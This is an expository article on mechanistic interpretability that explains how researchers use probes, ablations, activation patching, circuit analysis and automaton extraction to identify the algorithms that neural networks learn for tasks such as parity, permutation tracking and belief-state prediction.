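# Finding the algorithm inside a neural network: intermediate states, methods of discovery, and whether one true program can be identified

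## What it means to find the algorithm inside a network

A neural network is a computer program that performs repeated arithmetic on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the right ones. The people who build a network can therefore know every sum it performs and still be unable to say how it solves the problem. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as turning a network's inner computation into an algorithm that a person can follow. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. *Position* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) follows Turing and Knuth in defining it as a finite set of rules that transform inputs into outputs.

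The steps matter because two procedures can agree on every example tested and disagree on the next one. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that refuses a user's request. The model may have relied on an internal estimate of toxicity, or merely on the mention of some demographic group. The refusal looks the same from outside either way, but a model that relies on the toxicity estimate is much more likely to behave well on unfamiliar requests.

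### Three levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information, and explained them using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The most abstract level concerns what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds, which Marr derives from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, neither the order of the goods nor sorting them into two piles changes the total, and returning an item cancels its price. Those conditions define addition, whatever notation the machine uses. The middle level covers the notation and the algorithm. Most registers use ordinary decimal digits, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. The lowest level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's wires and transistors.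 Marr also mentions a machine built of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that runs a standard algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely. Even with a fixed notation, several algorithms can often do the same job, though one may be faster and another more tolerant of errors in the data. So you can't work out which algorithm a machine uses just from knowing that it adds.

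For a neural network, the top level includes the input-output function, and the bottom level is the weights and the arithmetic. Researchers have complete access to the bottom level, which no neuroscientist has for a brain, and can sample the top level as often as they like. They don't know the algorithm in the middle. Marr's evidence about algorithms came largely from behaviour, since different algorithms tend to fail in different ways under strain. With a network, researchers can also get evidence by changing something inside it.

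### One function, two programs

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The string 1,0,1,1 has three 1s, so its parity is 1. Here are two ways to compute parity, where ⊕ is addition with 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.

The first program keeps a running tally. It starts the tally at 0 and updates it at each bit: new tally = old tally ⊕ next bit. On 1,0,1,1 the tally runs 1, 1, 0, 1, and its last value is the answer. The second program combines the first two bits (1 ⊕ 0 = 1), combines the last two (1 ⊕ 1 = 0), and then combines the results (1 ⊕ 0 = 1).

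The two programs give the same answer for all sixteen four-bit strings, so comparing their answers cannot tell them apart. They differ in their intermediate states. The pairing program has a state for the parity of the last two bits. The tally program has no such state, because its third and fourth tallies also include the first two bits.

Swapping intermediate values shows the difference between the two programs. Suppose we run the pairing program on 1,0,1,1, but before the final step we replace its value for the last two bits with the value from a different string, 1,0,0,1. That value is 1 instead of 0, so the program computes 1 ⊕ 1 and outputs 0. Using the value from 0,0,0,1 also gives 0. The tally program has no single tally that gives 0 in both cases when we replace it with the corresponding tally from the other string.

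| State replaced while processing 1,0,1,1 | Output with the value from 1,0,0,1 | Output with the value from 0,0,0,1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing: parity of the last two bits | 0 | 0 |
| Tally after bit 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tally after bit 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tally after bit 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Tally after bit 4 | 0 | 1 |

No single tally behaves like the state in the pairing program. Showing this took two swaps, because with either swap alone, two of the tallies still seem to match that state. Experiments on real networks use many pairs of inputs for the same reason.

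### Where a network keeps its states

The parity programs write out their states, but a network's states have to be found among the numbers it computes. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A unit's activation is the number it takes on a given input, and a layer's activations together form a vector.

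A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next, so it suits the running tally. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) sketches how such a network could compute the parity of a sequence of 1s and −1s by flipping an internal switch at every −1, and notes that the task gets harder when the whole sequence arrives at once.

The transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes all the positions in parallel. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the vector at each position as a residual stream. The stream starts as the token's initial vector, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Attention heads, which are small parallel units within a layer, move information from one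 position's stream to another's. The layers between them, called MLPs, work on each position separately. A transformer could therefore compute the parity of four bits in pairs. One layer brings the third bit to the fourth position and combines the two there, and a later layer brings over the result for the first pair.

A state like "parity of the last two bits" need not sit in one unit. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, with matching changes to the weights around it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A variable may therefore lie along a direction that mixes hundreds of units. In their survey, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues use "mediator" for any intermediate state on the causal path from input to output. Candidates include whole layers, single units, groups of units and directions. A layer of *n* units has 2ⁿ possible groups, not counting directions.

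### Probes, ablations, swaps and circuits

Early networks were small enough to inspect directly. In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues examined each weight and activation in their networks to see whether the learned procedure matched the one a person would expect. Later networks were too large to inspect this way, so researchers came to rely on indirect evidence.

A probe is a simple model, often a weighted sum, trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. For example, researchers might feed a language model thousands of people's names and train a probe to predict each person's year of birth. If the probe works on new names, the activations contain information about birth years.

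Probes can also help to choose between algorithms, since algorithms differ in how soon they reach an answer. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) applies this idea to a harder task related to parity, in which a transformer must track the order of objects through a series of reshuffles. If the transformer composes the reshuffles one at a time, a probe at layer *l* should find the correct order for about *l* of the positions in the sequence. If it composes them in pairs, then pairs of pairs, the number should be about 2 to the power *l*. With sixteen reshuffles, a probe at layer three should therefore find the correct order for about three positions under the first algorithm and about eight under the second.

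A probe can't show that the network uses the information. Suppose the tally program leaves its four tallies on the page. Anyone can then work out the parity of the last two bits by comparing the second tally with the fourth, but the program never makes that comparison.

The same thing happens in real models. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted birth-year probes to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, and tested the direction each probe found. They took the component of the activations along that direction from a run about one person (the donor), born in the 1980s for example, and put it into a run about somebody born in the 1920s. If the model relied on the direction, its predicted decade should have moved toward the donor's. For the probe that predicted birth year best, the squared error against the donor's decade was 13.7, the same as without the swap. A probe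 with a penalty on large weights predicted birth year less well, but swapping along its direction cut the error to 7.1.

Along each principal direction of the activations (one of a set of uncorrelated axes), the probe's fitted weight equals covariance / (variance + λ/*n*), where the covariance is with the target, *n* is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get a very large weight from a slight correlation with the target. Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored their probes on the same 8,000 prompts, so overfitting probably inflates the unpenalised probe's score in Llama. But overfitting can't fully explain the failure, because they also found it in a toy transformer for which they had enumerated every input of up to eight symbols, which leaves no sampling noise to fit.

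*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined another kind of network. It compared deleting the directions that probes had identified with deleting random ones, and found that the probes' directions had no special causal importance.

Ablation removes part of a network, or blanks its output, to see what depends on it. One could set an attention head's output to zero and check whether the model still completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If the answer changes, the behaviour depends on that head in some way. But zero is not always a neutral value. Setting the pairing program's state for the last two bits to zero changes nothing on the input 1,0,1,1, because that state is already 0, but it flips the answer on 1,0,0,1. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and think it slightly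 more principled to substitute the average over a dataset.

A more stubborn difficulty is that the rest of the network responds. Researchers have repeatedly seen other components make up part of the loss after an ablation, so that the missing part looks less important than it was. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting their signal outright, Ahmad and colleagues turned it down in steps and measured 81 components further along. Of these, 52 turned out to be counterweights: they push against the main signal in the intact model, roughly in proportion to its strength, and ease off as it fades. On this account nothing switches on to repair the damage. The deletion also removes an opposition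 that was there all along. (The 81 were chosen for their links to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may not carry over to other components.)

Combining several ablations can reveal what a single ablation would miss. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe an experiment on mice preparing a movement during a delay. When the experimenters briefly silenced the relevant region in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, its activity did not recover before the delay ended. Together, the results showed that either half could hold the plan and restore the other, which silencing only one side could not have established.

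An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, is the swap from the parity example. It replaces an internal state with the value that state takes on another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, one runs a model on "The Louvre is in", saves some activations, and writes them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If "Paris" becomes more likely, those activations carry information about the landmark and the later computation uses it. If the saved activations come from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead, the same procedure can be used to find where the model stores the language. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report the further argument that such swaps give each component only values it takes on some input, unlike added noise or a fixed constant.

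The method only detects what differs between the two inputs. Both landmark prompts call for a location, so components that detect this will not show up. The result also depends on the direction of the swap. Suppose a component C is active only when A and B both are. Restoring A in a run where both are wrong does not activate C, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A in a run where both are right deactivates C. If either A or B is enough to activate C, restoring A alone activates it, while corrupting A alone has no effect on C because B keeps it active.

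Showing that a state affects the output does not explain what the state does. Hu and colleagues describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. To establish the role, they propose stating in advance what operation a component performs, then deriving what each intervention should change and what it should leave alone. The parity table is a small example of this. The usual score for a proposed algorithm is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

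A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is enough to produce a behaviour. The standard example concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Researchers test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour is left. The MIB benchmark uses the ratio (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)), where m measures the model's preference between the competing answers, C is the circuit alone, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component disabled. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full network's preference, but a smaller or different circuit might do so too. Readers also can't tell from a list of the 26 heads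 what any of them computes.

### Two directions of search

Researchers can use this evidence in two broad ways, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls "where-then-what" and "what-then-where".

In the where-then-what approach, researchers first look for a circuit in the network that reproduces the behaviour, then try to interpret its parts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats finding the responsible parts and interpreting them as distinct phases. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), software increasingly does the finding, but explaining the parts still largely requires human analysis. Researchers can therefore end up with an explanation made to fit the parts after the fact, and a high score for the circuit doesn't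 rule this out because the score doesn't test the explanation.

In the what-then-where approach, a researcher proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network's activations. Eberle and colleagues suggest route-finding on a graph as a good subject, because computer science already supplies candidate algorithms. Breadth-first search examines all the nearby points before moving outward, whereas depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes, so the two should leave different internal traces. The researcher then needs an alignment map, a function that says which part of the activations stands for which variable, and tests the map with swaps. If the algorithm and the network respond the same way to matching interventions, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. This approach can only confirm an algorithm that someone has thought of, and Méloux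 and colleagues know of no systematic way to choose the candidates.

Neither direction is certain to lead to a single answer. For example, someone could look for the pairing program in the tally program, which leaves all four of its tallies on the page. They could declare that "parity of the last two bits" is stored as the comparison between the second and fourth tallies. To swap in a new value, they would leave the second tally alone and rewrite the fourth until the comparison gives that value. Because the fourth tally is also the program's answer, the output changes to exactly what the pairing program would output after the same swap. This holds for every pair of inputs, so the tally program technically passes the test for working in pairs.

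This seems like cheating, but it is hard to say which rule it breaks. Méloux and colleagues borrow a term from statistics and call an explanation identifiable when only one explanation meets the criteria for a good one. We have to study networks whose workings people have tried to explain to learn whether probes, ablations and swaps can pick out one algorithm in a trained network or only rule some out.

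## Networks that track a state step by step

A finite automaton is a machine with a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and input symbol. It begins in a start state and accepts a string if reading that string leaves it in one of its accepting states. The set of strings it accepts is called its language. The running tally for parity is an automaton with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". It switches states when it reads a 1 and stays in the same state when it reads a 0. If "odd so far" is the accepting state, the automaton accepts exactly the strings with an odd number of 1s.

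An automaton consists only of states and transitions, so it is about the simplest hypothesis for what happens inside a network. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) point out that any recurrent network can be treated as a state machine, though possibly an infinite one, since its hidden state is a vector of real numbers. The interesting case is when those vectors fall into a few groups that behave like the states of a small automaton.

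### The smallest automaton for a language

Different automata can accept the same language. For example, a machine can count 1s modulo four, cycling through states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and accept in states 1 and 3. It accepts the same strings as the two-state tally.

In the late 1950s John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed how to define states from the language alone. Two strings belong to the same class if, whatever continuation we add to both, the results are either both in the language or both outside it. The strings 1 and 111 are in the same class because both contain an odd number of 1s. The strings 1 and 11 are in different classes because only one of them is in the language, even with nothing added. The Myhill-Nerode theorem states that a language is regular, meaning that some finite automaton recognises it, exactly when it has finitely many classes. The smallest automaton that recognises it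 has one state per class, and any other of that size is identical except for the names of its states.

So every regular language has a standard form, but that form depends only on which strings are accepted, not on the machine that accepts them. The modulo-four counter goes through four states even though its language needs only two. If we put it in state 3 when it should be in state 1, every later state will differ from what it would have been, but the answers won't change. A swapping experiment that scores only the answers would not detect the extra distinction.

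If a recurrent network always answers correctly, it must contain the smallest automaton for the task. When two strings lead to the same hidden vector, the network gives the same answers for all their continuations. Since those answers are correct, the two strings must also lead to the same state of the smallest automaton. Every hidden vector the network can reach therefore corresponds to one state of that automaton, and the transitions match as well. We can conclude this without inspecting the network, but we don't know how many finer distinctions it makes within a state, how it arranges the vectors, or what arithmetic takes it from one vector to the next.

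### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

Christian Omlin and Lee Giles published an early extraction method in 1996. As Weiss and colleagues describe it, the method divides the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, which splits the space of hidden vectors into boxes, and treats each box as a state. It starts from the box that holds the initial vector, feeds in each symbol, records which box the network reaches, and repeats this until no new boxes appear. A single vector represents each box. Omlin and Giles demonstrated the method on networks with eight hidden units, where two intervals per unit make 256 boxes. With fifty units, there would be about 10¹⁵. Other researchers instead clustered a sample of hidden vectors with the k-means algorithm, which places a chosen number of centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. In both methods the researcher fixes the grouping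 beforehand, and neither method corrects it if it puts together vectors that behave differently.

Weiss and colleagues found a way to correct it as they went. They used L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 that learns an automaton by querying a teacher, with the trained network as the teacher. L* uses two kinds of query. The first is whether a given string is in the language, which they could answer by running the network on the string. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a string on which it fails. Nobody can check every string, so Weiss and colleagues built another automaton by grouping the network's hidden vectors, starting with all of them in one group, and compared it with the proposal. Wherever the two automata disagreed on a string, they ran the network on it. If the result contradicted the proposal, the string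 was a counterexample, and if it contradicted the grouping, they split a group in two.

This method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. For networks with up to 500 hidden units, trained on random languages that needed ten states, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on about 99.9% of random strings of length 1,000. The equal-interval method, given 1,000 seconds on the same networks, never completed an automaton and often produced more than 60,000 states.

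The counterexamples can also reveal errors that a test set misses. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, but the extraction soon showed that it wrongly accepted "25.net". The extraction never produced a good automaton for this network (one proposal had 134 states and did little better than guessing), and Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what the network learned.

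A successful extraction reveals less about the inside of the network than it seems to. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the network outputs it has collected, and the hidden vectors serve only to find counterexamples. The result is the network's input-output function in Myhill and Nerode's standard form. Weiss and colleagues could have kept the automaton they built from the hidden vectors, which is closer to the network's own states, but it was often less accurate.

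### From hidden states to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a method that trains the smallest recurrent network that can do a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and looks for a pattern in its hidden vectors. If the vectors form clusters and the number of clusters is a power of two, MIPS labels the clusters with bits. If the vectors form a regular grid, it labels the points with integers. The network's update rule then becomes a lookup table from bits to bits or from integers to integers. MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces the table and writes the formula in Python.

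In the best example, a network adds two binary numbers, receiving one pair of digits at a time. Its hidden vectors form four tight clusters, which encode two bits that give the output digit and the carry. The extracted program computes the output digit as carry ⊕ first digit ⊕ second digit, and sets the new carry to 1 when at least two of those three are 1. This is the carrying procedure of Marr's cash register, in binary. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers, including ones far outside the test set.

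MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues had excluded every task that their recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly, so for each of the 30 tasks MIPS failed, a network had learned a working procedure that MIPS couldn't extract. Sometimes noise in the hidden vectors corrupted a few entries of the lookup table. In other cases, such as reporting the most frequent digit so far, the network stored its information in a continuous quantity, which had no clusters to find. MIPS reached its limits on small tasks, extracting the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four, and addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4.

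Even where MIPS succeeded, some of the neatness of the extracted programs comes from MIPS itself. For a task that asks for the sum of the last five numbers, Michaud and colleagues print two programs extracted from a trained network. With the simplifying step, the program keeps the last five numbers in five variables and adds them up. Without it, the program has five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, mixes them at every step, and gets its answer by subtracting one of them from 483. Both are correct, because the simplifying step changes the coordinates of the hidden state without changing any output, just as rotating a residual stream does. When MIPS labels four clusters with two bits, it also tries all 24 possible labelings and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Preferring short programs is reasonable, but that preference comes from the researcher, and nothing in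 the network determines that the first variable is "the previous number" rather than some mixture of five.

Later work has relied less on the idea that a network's states are discrete. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes two contrasting studies. Tamkin and colleagues (2024) forced networks to use a discrete code during training, and could then control the networks through that code on a finite-state task. Torre and colleagues (2025) analyzed recurrent networks that imitate a machine with random transitions between discrete states, and found that the networks do this through smooth, continuous dynamics. Other researchers have tried to explain every detail of tiny recurrent networks that find the second-largest number in a list.

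In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) looked for the transition itself in a network of 280 million parameters. They trained it on Python sessions in which commands shuffle the values of five variables and occasional print statements reveal part of the result. The network is a linear RNN, which multiplies its hidden state at each step by a matrix that depends on the input. In each head, the matrix multiplies one direction by 1 − β, where the head computes β from the input, and leaves the other directions unchanged. When β is 2, the factor is −1 and the matrix is a reflection. The task calls for reflections because swapping two coordinates of a vector is a reflection.

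One head, in layer 12, had a β close to 2 almost all the time. Siems and colleagues then scaled down β in each head of that layer in turn, so that factors below zero were impossible. The network's accuracy on the variables dropped only when they did this to the head with β near 2. They had predicted from the mathematics which operation a state-tracking head must perform, and this head performs it.

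### Reaching a state without visiting the ones before it

A transformer has no hidden state to carry from one symbol to the next. It could imitate an automaton by computing one transition per layer, but a string of 100 symbols would then take 100 layers, and transformers typically have far fewer layers than their inputs have symbols. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked how such shallow networks get the right state.

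In Liu and colleagues' construction, the network works with transformations instead of states. Any stretch of input maps each state the automaton could start in to the state it ends in. For parity, the stretch 101 leaves the state as it was and the stretch 100 flips it. For an automaton with five states, the map is a table of five entries. The tables for two neighbouring stretches combine into one for the joint stretch, and the grouping doesn't affect the result, so the network can combine tables in pairs, as the pairing program does for parity. This procedure is called an associative scan. The length covered doubles with every layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 symbols. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate every finite automaton this way, with a number of layers that grows as the logarithm of the input length.

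Some automata allow even shallower shortcuts. One layer is enough for parity, because attention can count the 1s in the whole string and the MLP can then compute whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues proved that a fixed depth is enough for inputs of any length for a large class of automata, those that can be built from counters and resettable memory cells. Tracking the order of five objects through arbitrary reshuffles falls outside this class. No fixed depth is enough for that task unless two classes of circuits that most theorists believe to be different are the same.

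These results concern what a transformer could do. To see what training produces, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on 19 automata with strings of length 100. The best network for each automaton exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings. They do not claim that the networks follow the constructions in the proofs, but for parity, the errors are evidence that the network counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd. A network that did this should fail on counts that were rare in training, where about half the symbols were 1s. When Liu and colleagues moved the proportion away from a half, accuracy fell on strings with unfamiliar counts. A recurrent network trained on the same task made no errors.

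The count can take 101 values on a string of 100 symbols, whereas the smallest parity automaton has only two states. An automaton extracted from this transformer's answers would correctly describe the function it computes on familiar strings, but would give a misleading picture of how the transformer computes it.

### Two ways to compose permutations

Li and colleagues tried to identify the process directly in language models that track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 reshuffles, also called permutations. In most experiments, they trained the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, to output the correct order after every reshuffle. They wrote down four candidate algorithms and found no evidence of two of them: one that applies the reshuffles in sequence, a layer at a time, and one that does everything in a fixed number of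 layers. Each trained model showed the signs of one of the other two.

The first of these is the associative scan, in which each layer doubles the number of reshuffles combined at a position. After two layers, for example, the eighth position in the text holds the combined effect of reshuffles 5 to 8, and after three it holds the effect of all eight. The network computes the seventh position's result in parallel and doesn't need it to compute the eighth's.

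The other mechanism first computes a simpler property, parity. Any permutation can be built from swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which is the same however the permutation is built. The parity of a series depends only on whether it contains an even or odd number of odd permutations, so a transformer can compute it in a few layers by counting them. Parity rules out half of the possible orders (60 of 120 for five objects), and a scan then determines which of the remaining orders is correct.

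The two kinds of model differed in how early a linear probe could detect parity. The probe succeeded from the early layers on in the parity-first models, but only at the last layer, or not at all, in the pure scan models. A probe for the final order did not distinguish them, because in both it improved with depth at the exponential rate that a scan predicts.

The interventions agreed with the probes. Li and colleagues changed the first reshuffle in a series and ran the model on the altered series. At a chosen layer, they restored the original activations for all positions up to some point and checked whether the model returned to its original answer. In a scan, information about the first reshuffle moves to later positions in jumps that double in length, so a longer stretch must be restored at deeper layers. The pure scan models showed this pattern. The parity-first models also had a broad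 middle region where restoring the activations recovered only part of the answer when the altered series had a different parity. The last position had already received the wrong parity in an early layer, so the model gave an order with the wrong parity even though the rest of its information was correct.

Other evidence was consistent with this. Only the parity-first models had attention heads in their early layers that picked out the odd permutations. On series longer than those in training, parity-first models still got the parity right after they began to get the order wrong, whereas scan models began to get both wrong at the same length. The training curves also differed, with parity-first models learning parity over the full length before they learned the order.

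Several independent signs that agree make a good case, but Li and colleagues call them necessary conditions, not sufficient ones. Restoring activations shows which positions carry information about the first reshuffle, but it doesn't show that the vector at position 8 after two layers represents only the product of reshuffles 5 to 8. One could test this by replacing that vector with one for the product of four different reshuffles and checking whether the model outputs the order that follows from the new product.

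Which mechanism a model learned depended partly on the order of its training examples, even among otherwise identical models. Model size mattered little, while architecture and starting weights mattered more. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms. Pythia models that had already trained on ordinary text mostly learned the scan, and those that started from random weights mostly learned parity first. When Li and colleagues first trained a Pythia model to predict parity alone, it went on to learn the parity-first mechanism, even if it had already trained on ordinary text. When they first trained a fresh model to predict the next symbol in documents with a simple topic structure, it always learned the scan. All these models do the same task, so the task doesn't determine which algorithm a model learns. The scan models tended to perform better on long series.

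The training data helped these transformers a lot by giving them the correct order at every position. Siems and colleagues found that when the print statements in their Python sessions became rarer, transformers quickly lost the ability to track the variables, and one trained from scratch never learned to. Much larger models have trouble as well. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They did well when each command just gave a variable a new value, but when commands incremented or swapped variables, accuracy fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input.

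### When the state is only probable

A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols, and unlike the inputs in the earlier examples, they don't determine the state. The observer can at most have a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the symbols seen so far.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and starts over. An observer who joins at an unknown moment gives each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, it is either the fixed 1 or the random bit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, because the random bit is 1 only half the time. The observer therefore gives a probability of 2/3 that a random bit comes next and 1/3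 that the fixed 0 does. If the second symbol is also a 1, it must be the random bit, so the observer knows that a 0 follows. In general, the observer applies Bayes' rule after each symbol. If η is the current belief written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities for emitting symbol x while moving from one state to another, the new belief after seeing x is ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries.

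Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict such processes and looked for the belief states in the residual stream. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers of the network's last layer to the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared in the map's outputs. It became sharper during training. It still appeared when they fitted the map on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest, but it collapsed to a point when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

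Shai and colleagues also tested whether the map was just picking up the next-symbol predictions that the network has to make. They used another process, which emits two random bits followed by their XOR, because many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) and matched those between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). For this process they had to pool the activations of all layers, since no single layer contained the full arrangement of beliefs.

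Belief states are the counterpart of Myhill and Nerode's classes for automata, because a predictor must distinguish two histories if they lead to different expectations about the future. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that a recurrent network which predicts as well as possible must hold all these distinctions in its hidden state. Finding them in a recurrent network therefore confirms that it predicts well. The implication is less clear for a transformer, which can look back at earlier symbols whenever it needs them. The linear layout isn't necessary either, since a hand-built transformer solves the XOR process perfectly without one, so its presence in trained networks is a finding about training. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses these representations to carry out Bayesian updates.

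X tested the transitions between states by training small transformers on processes with four hidden states and six symbols. The processes came in three versions that differed only in how clearly the symbols revealed the state. All the networks came within about 0.02 nats (a unit of information) of the best possible prediction. X sorted their activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states, and counted how often one cluster followed another on new sequences. These counts give estimated transition probabilities to compare with the true ones. The errors below are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are zero when two sets of probabilities agree. For the shuffled column, X scrambled the sequence of recovered states.

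| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Shuffled states | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.379 | 0.120 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.355 | 0.271 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.367 | 0.350 |

In the easy version, clustering recovered the transitions better than in the shuffled control but not clearly better than in an untrained network, so the result is not evidence of learning. Three of the four states in this version emit a favourite symbol at least 72% of the time, and presumably even random weights pass along enough of the latest symbol for clustering to pick up the state. Training clearly improved the recovered transitions only in the medium version. In the hard version, the clusters did no better than chance, although the network predicted almost perfectly.

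X also swapped activations between sequences. If the clusters are states that the network uses, swapping in an activation from the same cluster should change the prediction less than swapping in one from a different cluster. The difference was 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium one and 0.002 in the hard one. A tiny difference is expected in the hard version, because all the states emit nearly the same symbols and knowing the state hardly affects the best prediction. But it means that a network can predict a process with four discrete states about as well as possible without containing four discrete states itself.

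*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a similar complication in a more realistic setting. A language model learned from text that another model had written while moving through eight hidden states arranged in a ring. The belief over the eight states could be read linearly from its activations, but the R² was only about 0.08 lower for a control model that had seen the eight states as often. Given enough text from one state, a model can fairly easily identify that state without knowing anything about the ring, so only the remaining 0.08 seems to reflect knowledge of how one state leads to the next.

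How, then, does a transformer arrive at its beliefs? Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined the weights of a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. Bayes' rule needs the previous belief before it can compute the next, and a single attention layer cannot work through a sequence like that. Instead, the network starts from the long-run frequency of each hidden state and adds a separate correction for every earlier symbol:

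estimate = Pr(state) + Σ [Pr(state | symbol *s*) − Pr(state)], summed over all earlier positions and the current one.

Each correction depends on only one symbol, and its weight shrinks by a constant factor with each step further back that symbol is, 0.55 in Piotrowski and colleagues' main example. They derived the weights and directions of the corrections from the theory, and both closely matched the trained network. The sum of the corrections traces out a different fractal from that of the correct beliefs. This fractal is visible in the residual stream after attention, and the MLP then bends it into the right one. So a network can end up with the belief states that Bayes' rule gives while going through intermediate values that Bayes' rule never produces. Looking only at the last layer can confirm that the beliefs are there, but it wouldn't reveal these intermediate values.

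Even an analysis at this level leaves room for another description. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on a different process with three hidden states and concluded that it uses a finite window: attention collects the most recent symbols, and a linear map turns them into a prediction. The learned map was almost identical to the best possible one for an eight-symbol window. They also compared 12 pretrained language models with several classical prediction methods on 75 processes, and no single method matched the models in every case. In the Mess3 network, a symbol's weight shrinks by a factor of 0.55 per step, so a symbol eight steps back has less than 1% of the weight of the latest one. An eight-symbol window would therefore probably fit that network fairly well too.

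## Base-digit extraction and quantities a network represents but does not use

A recurrent network that always answers correctly for an automaton has to distinguish that automaton's states. For most other tasks, a formula for the answer suggests some intermediate values, but a network may reach the answer without using them. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) studies a task whose formula is short enough to test each part separately.

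### The task and the obvious algorithm

The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and returns the digit at that position when one writes N in base B. Positions count from the right, starting at 0. For example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so in base 16 it has the digit 15 at position 0 and again at position 1. Position 2 is empty, so the answer there is 00. (The network writes every digit as a two-figure decimal number.) The general formula is

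answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod B" means taking the remainder after dividing by B.

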